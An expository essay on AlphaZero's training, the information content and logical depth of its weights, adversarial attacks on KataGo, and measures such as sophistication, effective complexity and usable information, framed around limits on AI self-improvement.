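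The loop works because the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network does on its own. Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator. The network learns to imitate the search's choices, and a search that starts from the improved network then picks stronger moves again. AlphaGo Zero tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped the test and always used the latest weights.

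### Nine hours of chess

Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind published two sets of AlphaZero results, the first in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and the second in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (*Science*, December 2018). In both, training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each. The self-play games ran on 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, while newer chips, 64 in the first paper and 16 in the second, adjusted the weights.

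| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play games, 2017 | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time, 2017 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Training time, 2018 | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Match result, 2017 (100 games) | 28 wins, 72 draws | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | 60 wins, 40 losses |
| Match result, 2018 | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | won 91.2% | won 61% |

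The chess score looks the least impressive because strong players draw so often. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) rated the achievements in Go and shogi higher. Each program had one minute per move in the 2017 chess match, and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move in the 2018 match. In further matches in 2018, AlphaZero beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It also beat the original opponent with only a tenth of that opponent's thinking time. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

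Running 5,000 chips for nine hours provides as much computation as running one chip for five years. The 13-day Go run is equivalent to about 178 years on one chip.

### Skill with the search switched off

A test by Silver and colleagues helps show how much of this skill is in the weights and how much the program computes during a game. They took a version of AlphaGo Zero that didn't search and played the move with the highest p, and compared it with the full program and with DeepMind's earlier ones, which had learned partly from human games. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

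| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, five seconds of search per move | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, no search | 3,055 |

With one pass and no search, the network therefore plays almost as well as the program that beat the European champion, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors. But it is 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that it would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The three-day training run did 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, and at that speed five seconds is enough for about 20,000.

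AlphaZero's skill can't be divided into 3,055 points from the weights and 2,130 from the search, because the contribution of each depends on the other. At the start of training, the program had the same search procedure but played at random, since a search is of little use when every evaluation in it is noise. The weights and the search do differ clearly in when the computing happens. The weights hold the results of work done before the game, and the search does more of the same kind of work for the current position.

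### A bound on the weights

AlphaZero's network has about 20 blocks, each with two layers of 3 × 3 filters between 256 channels. That comes to roughly 24 million weights, or some 750 million bits at 32 bits per weight. Their Kolmogorov complexity must be far lower. If θₙ stands for the weights after n steps, the non-increase law gives

K(θₙ) ≤ K(code) + K(seed) + K(n) + c.

The code includes the rules of the game, the search, the shape of the network and all the settings. A megabyte, the same allowance as for the endgame generator, is probably generous. The seed, from which the program derives its random weights and random moves, needs no more than 64 bits, and the number of training steps takes fewer than 30. The weights therefore contain at most about 8 million bits of information, around 1% of the space they take up, and further training can add almost nothing to that.

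Strictly speaking, this applies only to a training run that can be repeated exactly. DeepMind's runs used thousands of chips in parallel, so the order in which games arrived presumably depended on accidents of timing. Recording which of 5,000 chips delivered each of the 44 million chess games could take 12 bits a game, or about 540 million bits, nearly as many as the weights themselves take up. The weights may therefore be quite complex, but those extra bits have little to do with chess. According to the *Science* paper by Silver and colleagues, independent training runs, which would have had different accidents of timing, all reached a similar strength. A slow, repeatable version of the program would presumably reach that strength too.

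Steven Byrnes's comparison of AlphaZero after one game and after 10²⁰ games separates complexity from skill even more sharply, because the source code for the two versions differs by about four characters. At the speed of the 2017 run, 10²⁰ games of Go would take about 18 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. The trained weights have nearly the same complexity as the source code, but someone who wants to play soon will prefer the weights because they can choose a move in a fraction of a second. If description length is measured under a time limit, the source code alone is enough only when the limit leaves time for the training run.

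### What training extracts from the rules

Chess, shogi and Go are finite games without hidden information, so the rules determine the best move in every position. The endgame tables give these moves for chess positions with few pieces. AlphaZero's training works out some of the rules' consequences and stores them in a form the network can use quickly, without adding any facts to the rules.

AlphaZero gets its first correct information from the ends of games. While the network is still random, its evaluations of opening positions are meaningless, but when a simulation reaches checkmate, the program scores it correctly using the rules. The network can learn to recognize positions just before the end, then positions from which a search can reach those, and so on backwards. This resembles the retrograde analysis that produces endgame tables, except that AlphaZero visits only a tiny sample of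 positions and has to generalize to the rest. Self-play also keeps the difficulty suitable because the opponent is always exactly as strong as the learner. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, with examples ordered from easy to hard.

AlphaGo Zero's progress fits this account. After three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of which groups live and which die, and after 70 it played balanced games with several battles at once. It didn't learn everything in the order humans do. Beginners learn early about ladders, which are chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

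The search can't do the job without the results. If the network trained only to agree with its own search, a shared misjudgement could persist, because the search relies on the network's evaluations. The result z comes from the rules, whatever the network believes. It's a crude correction, with a single number for the whole game, and it records only which of two imperfect players won. But over millions of games it's enough to pull v towards the truth about the positions that actually occur. (A language model that trains on its own output has no such free referee unless its task comes with one.)

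Silver and colleagues also tested whether learning from human games would have worked better. They trained an identical network to predict the moves of strong human players, and it got 60.4% of them right. The self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves but beat the player trained on human games within 24 hours of training.

### Trading training for search in Hex

If weights store the results of earlier searching, more training should make it possible to search less. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero players for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far his players were from perfect play, which is impossible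 in full-sized Go or chess. His best players were on a par with MoHex, and the fastest needed a little under three hours of training on a single graphics card to play almost perfectly on the 9 × 9 board.

Once training began to help, every tenfold increase in computation added about 500 Elo points, so a player trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two games in three. Jones notes that this would also happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won, though he thinks the resemblance may be a coincidence.

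Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. Going from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 takes six steps, so it multiplied the computing by about 118,000, even though the rules for the two boards differ by one digit. The networks also had to grow. The largest that Jones used for the smallest board had four layers of two neurons, and the largest for the biggest board had eight layers of 1,024. Networks that were too small stopped improving at some level however long they trained. So Byrnes's 10²⁰ games wouldn't necessarily produce a perfect Go player, because a network of fixed size can store only a limited amount.

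Jones then let trained players search between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a player needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one position. By this rule, a player that searches 225 positions per move could play equally well searching only one if it had 100 times as much training.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the program will play. Suppose training takes a million units of computing and search takes 15 units per move. Ten times the training takes 9 million more units and saves 14 units on each move, so it reduces total computing after about 640,000 moves. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search during play would take much less computing, and was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. His explanation is that search only has to solve the position on the board,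 while training has to prepare for every position that might come up.

Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found similar patterns for Connect Four and Pentago in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022). They also worked out the best network size for a given amount of computing. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a designer can use such laws to choose the network size before training. In all these games, the source code stays practically the same length while skill, computing and stored size increase together.

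### Strategies that beat superhuman Go programs

In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spots as the player. A mistake that neither side can exploit may never affect the result of a game, and then nothing corrects it.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found such a mistake in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary learned to make KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, and then to capture the ring. It won 97% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, and could still win when KataGo used ten million. One of the researchers learned to play the strategy by hand and beat several superhuman programs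 with it.

The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats the amateurs, so the three form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Jones points out that Elo ratings assume there are no such circles. A rating of 5,185 describes how a program does against the opponents in the test and is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made positions with rings to a small fraction of its training games. The researchers themselves tried nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from local patterns, with a transformer, in case the local patterns were to blame. Then they trained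 new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions | bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | elongated ring | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

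In the "gift" attack, which works without a ring, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason, and the rule against repeating a position then prevents it from capturing one in return. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

A defended program almost always beat the attacks it had trained on, and the elongated ring won only 4% of its games once the defender ran 4,096 simulations. But every defence failed against some new attack. Because the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A player that only meets its equal may never explore the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but in the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them.

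KataGo suffers these defeats because self-play makes a program strong in the positions it visits, and the rules of Go allow vastly more positions than that. The defeats don't show that KataGo is too short a program. A novice can learn to defend against the ring from a brief explanation, so the missing knowledge takes very few bits, and the network has plenty of room for it. Legg's theorem doesn't explain the defeats either. Under that theorem, every predictor fails on a sequence constructed to defeat it, and here too the adversary has a copy of the program it attacks. But the rules of Go determine a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and training has not found it.

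### What players have learned from AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that Go professionals use, then came to favour variations that were previously unknown. AlphaZero likewise found the popular human chess openings by itself. In *AlphaZero*, a post on DeepMind's website (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), the chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler compares studying the program's games to finding the secret notebooks of a great player. AlphaZero values material less than other engines do, gives up pieces early for advantages that only appear much later, and aims its pieces at the enemy king. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu was struck by its tendency to move its king to the centre of the board, which contradicts shogi theory.

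In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to people. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to chess concepts, and kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were unusual in human games. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four did better the second time, but the sample was small, and doing better on chosen positions doesn't prove that they would win more games.

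Still, if a grandmaster can learn an idea from a handful of positions, the idea must have a short description, at least given what a grandmaster already knows. Yet centuries of play hadn't made it common knowledge, and AlphaZero took millions of games to find it.

### What the designers supplied

AlphaZero's designers gave it more than the rules, as Silver and colleagues describe in their 2017 paper. The network receives the board as a stack of grids, a format that suits a convolutional network. Chess uses 119 grids, which include the positions after recent moves, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The network's output has a place for each of 4,672 conceivable chess moves. The designers set a maximum game length and adjusted the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board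 gives an equivalent position. AlphaZero did not use this fact, but still won about 60% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

These details take few bits and fit within the megabyte allowed for the code, but some of the designers' choices mattered a great deal. Silver and colleagues compared networks that had trained on the same set of games. Replacing an older type of network with a residual one, a design from image recognition, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network instead of two for moves and values added about 600 more. The designers also tuned the settings of AlphaGo Zero's search automatically, and AlphaZero reused those settings for all three games.

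Two earlier Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned by self-play from the rules, but reached only a weak amateur level. The rules gave them the same information as AlphaGo Zero, but their method of extracting it was worse. The better method has a short description, but researchers took decades to find it, and AlphaZero's nine hours of chess training don't include that time.

Most of what AlphaZero's designers supplied was not specific to one game. The same network design and nearly the same settings worked for chess, shogi and Go, so the bits that describe them can't contain the skills that differ between the three trained programs. An AI system that had to find such a method itself would be doing the designers' work. AlphaZero never attempts this; it improves its weights but does not change its learning algorithm.

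### When the rules are unknown

AlphaZero needs the rules at every step of its search, because they determine which position follows a move. DeepMind's MuZero, published in full in 2020, searches with learned predictions instead. It turns what it observes into a list of numbers, and a network learns to predict how a move will change that list and what reward will follow. MuZero played chess, shogi and Go about as well as AlphaZero, and also learned dozens of Atari video games, whose rules nobody had written down in a form that a search could use.

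The rules are now in the environment, which accepts MuZero's moves and returns the results. A video game is itself a program, so MuZero and the game together still form a closed system, and the bound on the weights holds with the length of the game's code added. If the environment is a road or a warehouse, no one has a short program for it, and every observation can bring in bits that no amount of self-play would have produced. A better driver may then need to be more complex, and the theorem behind the length ceiling doesn't rule this out, because the system is no longer closed.

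## Logical depth, sophistication and effective complexity

AlphaZero's trained weights have about the same Kolmogorov complexity as its source code, and far less than a file of coin flips of the same length. Anyone who still wants a ceiling on self-improvement could try replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that gives coin flips a low score and a strong player a high one. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed several measures that meet the first requirement.

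The five test cases are a million zeros, a million coin flips, the first million digits of π, the seven-piece chess endgame table, and AlphaZero's chess weights.

### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, defined an object's logical depth as the running time of the shortest program that prints it. He treats each program that prints the object as a hypothesis about how the object came to exist. The shortest program is the hypothesis with the fewest assumptions, so its running time indicates how long the object's most plausible history was. *Organized Complexity* (2016) defends the idea by pointing out that a program that needs a random string would work just as well with a different one, so the particular bits have no value.

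The running time of the shortest program alone would be an unreliable measure. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a century, while another has 1,003 bits and takes a second. Three bits are poor evidence for a century of computing, and on a slightly different universal machine the fast program might be the shorter one. Bennett therefore also admits programs that are a little longer than the shortest. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, write the definition as

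Depth_z(x) = min { T(p) : p prints x and l(p) ≤ C(x) + z }

Here T(p) is the number of steps that p takes, C(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x when programs don't have to mark their own end, and z is the significance level. In the example, the depth is a century if z is 0, 1 or 2, and one second if z is 3 or more.

Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, prefers a slightly different version of logical depth. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. He calls those s bits ad hoc assumptions. Anyone who believes that the object has a shorter history would have to accept all of them as coincidence.

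Even with the significance level, depth can be unstable. *On the logical depth function* (2013) proves that for some infinite sequence of strings, changing the significance level by one bit changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function. A depth value therefore means little unless it is stated with its significance level.

| Object | What is proved about its depth | What is only plausible |
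|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Shallow: a simple loop prints them | Nothing is left open |
| A million coin flips | Shallow, except for about one series in a million | That a particular series is shallow |
| A million digits of π | At most a few seconds of computing, if z is a few thousand bits | That this also holds for smaller z |
| Seven-piece endgame table | At most about 10²⁰ steps, if z is 8 million bits | That no program of similar length is much faster |
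| AlphaZero's chess weights | At most about five years on one chip, if z is 8 million bits and the run is repeatable | That no program of similar length is much faster |

Coin flips are logically shallow because a program that contains the results verbatim runs quickly and is almost always close to the shortest program that prints them. Bennett notes that nobody can prove a particular string is random, so the proof applies to coin tossing in general, not to any one file of results.

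The endgame table is a better candidate for depth. At the upper estimate of 10²⁰ steps, its generator takes several hundred thousand steps for each bit of the finished table. Printing the table from a complete listing would be much faster, but the listing is 18 million times as long as the generator, which makes it a very implausible explanation of the table's origin. It is not known whether a program slightly longer than the generator could produce the table in an hour. Bennett writes that a deep object can be proved deep with exponential effort. For a generator of 8 million bits, that could mean examining about 2^8,000,000 programs.

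Accidents of timing in AlphaZero's real training run may have made its weights more complex, but they shouldn't matter much for depth. Bennett imagines replacing every accident in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The resulting organisms would have very low Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same depth as the real ones.

How much computing went into the weights also depends on whether one counts total work or elapsed time. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) proposes a version of depth that counts the steps of the shortest parallel computation. With enough chips, AlphaZero could play the games for each training step at once, so the number of games would hardly affect this measure. The 700,000 training steps would still have to run in sequence, unless someone found a shortcut.

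### The slow growth law

Bennett's main theorem about depth is that a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses random numbers can do so only with low probability.

The proof uses his compressibility version of the definition. Suppose that a fast program f turns x into y, and that y is d-deep with s bits of significance. Take any program q that prints x quickly. Running q and then f prints y, and if this takes fewer than d steps in all, q and f together must be compressible by at least s bits. The code for f can account for at most l(f) of those bits, plus a constant. So q must be compressible by at least

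s − l(f) − c

bits. This holds for every fast program q, so x was already deep before f did anything to it. For example, let y be 10²⁰ steps deep with a million bits of significance, and let f be 10,000 bits long and run for 10¹⁵ steps. Then x was already almost 10²⁰ steps deep, with about 990,000 bits of significance. According to *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, Bennett chose this version of the definition because it seemed to give a stronger slow growth law.

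*Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof for infinite sequences. One of its examples is the infinite list of answers to the halting problem, which is deep. The list with every bit flipped must also be deep, because otherwise flipping the bits back would be a fast way to make a deep sequence from a shallow one.

Under the non-increase law, a closed system can run for a billion years and gain only a few bytes of Kolmogorov complexity. Under the slow growth law, it can keep gaining depth as long as it keeps computing, but it can't gain much quickly. In five months, the endgame generator produced a table that is plausibly much deeper than the generator itself. If an AI needed depth in order to improve, the slow growth law would mean that each improvement took computing time, but it wouldn't rule any of them out.

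(The starting point need not be shallow. Program code that people write may contain the results of decades of research, and the people themselves are products of evolution.)

A system can also gain depth quickly if it receives a deep object from outside. In Bennett's example, adding a single bacterium to a flask of sterile nutrient hardly changes the flask's energy but greatly increases its depth. The billions of bacteria that descend from it add very little more, because copying is fast and so, under the law, can't create much depth. The million cooperating copies of an AI that Byrnes mentions would likewise be about as deep as one copy, though they could get far more work done.

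### Sophistication

The mathematician Moshe Koppel measures length rather than time. His *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication* (1987) formalizes how "evolved" an object is as depth, and how much planning went into it as sophistication.

Koppel splits a description of x into a program and its input data. The program must halt on all data. Given other data, it would print other objects of the same kind, so the program contains the regularities and the data contain the details specific to x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest program among all splits whose total length is close to the minimum.

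A simpler version uses sets. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, define it as

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x is in S, and K(S) + log |S| ≤ K(x) + c }

Here S is a finite set of strings, |S| is the number of strings in it, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and then halts. Picking x out of S takes log |S| more bits. The condition requires K(S) + log |S| to exceed the length of the shortest description of x by at most c bits.

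For the million coin flips, let S be the set of all strings of a million bits. A short program lists them, and log |S| is a million, which is about K(x). The sophistication is therefore only a few bits more than it takes to write down the number "one million". For the million zeros, let S contain nothing but the string itself. This always works, so

soph_c(x) ≤ K(x) + a constant,

and anything with a short program has low sophistication. The digits of π have a sophistication of at most a few thousand bits, and the endgame table of at most about 8 million, out of 1.5 × 10¹⁴. All of this is proved, with the usual exception of a few unlucky series of coin flips.

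The accidents of timing in AlphaZero's training don't raise the sophistication of its weights much. Aaronson and colleagues show that almost every output of a short random program has low sophistication. Here S can be the set of all weights the training run was about equally likely to produce. Describing S takes the code and a few more bits, so even the real weights have sophistication of at most about 8 million bits.

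Some strings of n bits have a sophistication close to n. The only known way to construct one is a diagonal argument, which builds a string that avoids every simple set. The construction also depends on the rule that the program for S must halt. Without that rule, S could always be the set of all strings no more complex than x, which a short program can list even though it can't determine when the list is complete.

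Nobody can prove that a particular string is highly sophisticated. Fix a system of axioms, such as those of set theory, and suppose there were a proof from them that K(x) > L for some particular x. A short program could go through all proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes such a statement, and print that x. If L is larger than the length of the program, then x has a description shorter than L, which contradicts K(x) > L. This is Chaitin's incompleteness theorem. Sophistication exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, so a proof that soph_c(x) is above L plus that constant would also prove K(x) > L, and is therefore impossible. The limit is the same for every string, whatever its length. A program that lists the theorems of set theory probably fits into some tens of thousands of bits, so no proof from those axioms could put the sophistication of the endgame table or of AlphaZero's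 weights much above that figure.

Proving that a particular string has low sophistication can be just as hard. For a given file of a million coin flips, it would require proving that the file's Kolmogorov complexity is close to a million bits.

Sophistication is also unstable, because a slightly larger allowance c can make it fall from nearly n to almost nothing. Coarse sophistication avoids this by adding the allowance to the score and taking the lowest total, min_c { c + soph_c(x) }. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved that coarse sophistication agrees, up to a term of order log n, with a kind of depth that measures time in Busy Beaver numbers, BB(1), BB(2), BB(3) and so on. So sophistication and depth are closely related, but only when time is measured on this scale, where five months of computing is negligible.

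### Effective complexity

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd had in mind a scientist who has some data x and wants a theory of the process that produced it. A theory here is a probability distribution E over strings, and Ay and colleagues made the idea precise. A good theory has to meet two conditions:

- The data must be typical. If H(E) is the entropy of E, its average uncertainty in bits, then x should have a probability not much below 2^−H(E).
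- The total K(E) + H(E), the length of the theory plus the uncertainty it leaves, must be at most K(x) + Δ, where Δ is a small allowance.

The effective complexity of x is the length K(E) of the shortest theory that meets both conditions. For coin flips, the best theory is that all strings of length n are equally likely. Describing it takes little more than log n bits, so a million flips have an effective complexity of 20 to 30 bits, plus a constant. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings of n bits have an effective complexity close to n. Without further conditions, the measure is nearly the same as sophistication defined by sets.

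Their most surprising theorem connects effective complexity with depth. Choose any computable function f that keeps increasing, such as a tower of exponents n storeys high. If the effective complexity of x exceeds

K(C(x)) + K(z) + K(f) + a constant,

then Depth_z(x) > f(C(x)). The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the complexity of x, which is less than 30 for a string of a million bits. The other terms are small as well. So as soon as a string has more than a few dozen bits of effective complexity, plus the constant, it takes longer to compute than a tower of exponents. Ay and colleagues compare this jump to a phase transition, like water freezing. (The theorem assumes a technical condition that most strings meet.)

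The proof shows why there are no intermediate cases. Suppose that some near-shortest program, of at most C(x) + z bits, prints x within the time limit that f sets. Consider the set of all strings that programs of at most that length print within the limit. We need only f and the number C(x) + z to describe this set. It has fewer than 2^(C(x)+z+1) members, so specifying one takes about C(x) bits. "A random member of this set" is therefore a good and very short theory of x.

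For the endgame table, let f(n) be 2ⁿ. The generator ran for fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a program for the table must surely be longer than 100 bits. Unless all the near-shortest programs are vastly slower than the one people wrote, the table has an effective complexity of a few dozen bits plus a constant, about the same as coin flips. The same goes for a repeatable version of AlphaZero's weights. The figure is far below the 8 million bits in their code because a near-shortest program can't be compressed further, so its own bits look random. The theory "something that a program of this length prints in this time" therefore counts even the rules of chess as random detail.

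Gell-Mann and Lloyd let a scientist add requirements that a theory must meet. If she thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137, she can accept only theories that predict it, and the effective complexity of the universe goes up. Someone could likewise accept only theories under which every set of weights wins at chess, but this could add little more than the length of a chess test to the weights' effective complexity. Ay and colleagues extend their theorem to such requirements, and each requirement raises the theorem's threshold only by the number of bits needed to state it.

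### The coffee automaton

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette wanted a measure that could rise and then fall as a system runs. When someone pours cream into coffee, the cup is easy to describe at the start (cream on top, coffee below) and again at the end (an even mixture). In between, the cream forms tendrils that take many more words to describe. The disorder, or entropy, however, increases the whole time.

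They simulated this on a square grid of cells. The top half starts full of cream and the bottom half full of coffee. In the interacting version, each step swaps two neighbouring particles, one of cream and one of coffee. In the non-interacting version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell.

They knew of no efficient way to estimate sophistication or depth, so they measured what they call apparent complexity, the Kolmogorov complexity of a blurred picture. They replaced each cell with the average of the square around it, sorted the averages into mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed, and compressed the result with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. They used the size of the compressed file as their estimate of complexity, and the compressed size of the unblurred grid as their estimate of entropy.

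In both versions, entropy rose while complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew roughly in proportion to the side length of the grid, and the time to reach the peak grew with the number of cells.

Part of this was an artefact. If a row's average lies near the border between "mixed" and "mostly cream", tiny fluctuations push its cells back and forth across the border, and the compressor has to record all these fluctuations. The researchers switched to seven shades and changed any cell within one shade of its row's most common shade to that shade. The interacting version still showed a peak, but the non-interacting version no longer became complex.

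For the non-interacting version, they proved that this is right. The particles move independently, so the expected amount of cream in a square depends only on its row and the time. With large enough squares, the actual amounts almost never stray far from the expected ones. After correction by at most one shade, the blurred picture has a complexity of at most

log n + log t + a constant,

where n is the side of the grid and t the number of steps. For a grid of 100 by 100 cells after 10,000 steps, this comes to about 20 bits plus the constant.

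Nobody has proved that the interacting version becomes complex. A compressor gives only an upper bound, and a better one might find a pattern that gzip missed. The paper discusses an earlier criticism of such compressors by Cosma Shalizi. In his notebook on algorithmic information theory, last updated in July 2025, Shalizi writes that no algorithm, including gzip, can approximate Kolmogorov complexity. Aaronson and colleagues got similar curves from several compressors, which makes a quirk of gzip an unlikely explanation but doesn't prove that the complexity is real.

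If the random moves come from a pseudorandom generator, the simulated cup is strictly a closed system. Its full state never contains much more information than the code, the seed and the number of steps, yet the complexity of the blurred picture can apparently grow with the size of the cup. This is possible because the blur prevents the observer from using the short description. Aaronson and colleagues admit that the choice of blur reflects human perception, but they argue that averaging over neighbouring cells is natural when particles only affect their neighbours.

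### Depth, usefulness and wisdom

Sophistication and effective complexity do not help defend the length ceiling, because neither measure distinguishes a superhuman chess player from noise. Logical depth comes closer, since it plausibly ranks the endgame table and AlphaZero's weights far above a string of zeros, a record of coin flips or the digits of π, and it reflects the amount of computation that went into the table and the weights.

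Depth measures only the computation needed to produce an object, not the object's usefulness. A seven-piece table for an unplayed variant of chess would take about as long to generate and would be about as deep, but it would be worthless in ordinary chess. Conversely, a program that plays king and queen against king perfectly can be shallow, because the few rules that force mate are short and fast. Aaronson and colleagues raise the related objection that running time is a doubtful proxy even for how complex something looks, since Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules, can produce intricate patterns in very little time.

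Depth also can't be computed in general. *Approximations of Algorithmic and Structural Complexity Validate Cognitive-behavioural Experimental Results* (2015) describes a practical substitute, the time it takes to decompress a compressed string. This measure would be misleading for the endgame table, because an engine can decompress de Man's files quickly, and that time doesn't reflect the five months of work. *Feasible Depth* replaces Bennett's unlimited programs with weaker ones, such as machines with a fixed number of internal states. Zeros and coin flips remain shallow under these definitions, and a slow growth law still holds, but such machines are far too weak to work out a chess endgame.

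In response to the objection that depth can't be computed, Bennett compares it to randomness. We can prove that coin tossing produces randomness, but not that a particular string is random. He argues that if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, we can similarly prove that certain processes produce deep objects, without proving that any particular object is deep.

He also names some distinctions that depth alone misses. An object is ambitious if running it as a program starts a long computation that eventually stops. The endgame generator is ambitious, but it contains no evidence that anyone has ever run it. An object is wise if it's deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. The finished endgame table is probably wise, since a short, fast program can use it to play out perfect games from trillions of positions. Chaitin's number Ω, the probability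 that a random program halts, encodes the answers to the halting problem in exponentially less space than a plain list does. But Ω isn't wise, because extracting those answers is too slow. It also isn't deep, since its digits are random.

Wisdom is the closest of these notions to capability because it includes both a task and the time needed to do it once the object is available. The task depends on what counts as "interesting", which Bennett leaves to the reader.

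Aaronson and colleagues argued that the outputs of simple programs have low sophistication, but noticed that the argument fails when the programs in the definition must run within a time limit. Finzi and colleagues impose such a limit in epiplexity, a measure related to sophistication. Under this measure, a deterministic computation can create information that an observer with limited time can learn.

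## Cellular automata, ciphers and information for observers with limited computing power

An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but a reader who can't break the cipher learns nothing from it. Shannon's theory of information and Kolmogorov complexity don't account for this, because they assume a reader with unlimited computing power. For a reader with limited time, a computation can create information, which the non-increase law seems to forbid. Most of the information a computer can create this way is noise, so a useful measure has to separate noise from what a reader could learn.

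### Usable information

Shannon measures the uncertainty about Y by its entropy H(Y), the average number of bits it takes to record Y. The mutual information

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces that uncertainty. Under the data processing inequality, no computation t on X alone can increase it:

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

By this measure, codebreakers achieve nothing. An intercepted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans before they decrypt it as afterwards.

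Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the reader to a set V of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(Y|X) is the shortest average code length for Y that any predictor in V achieves when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the same without X. The usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality can fail.

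Suppose a general will either attack (1) or retreat (0), with equal probability. He flips a coin to get a key bit k, and sends c, which is the plan if k is 0 and the opposite of the plan if k is 1. A spy obtains both c and k, but every predictor in V can look at only one of them. Each bit alone is 1 half the time whatever the plan, so the usable information is zero. A clerk then compares the two bits and writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The result is the plan, in a single bit that a predictor in V can read. This raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information with the plan stays at 1 bit.

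The same thing happens in machine learning. Xu and colleagues point out that no function of an image's pixels can have more mutual information with the image's label than the pixels themselves, yet deep networks are built to compute features that make the label easier to predict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a network's internal representation contains a fact in a form too tangled for a simple predictor to extract.

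Usable information also depends on the direction of the computation. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product. A function that is easy to compute but hard to undo is called a one-way function.

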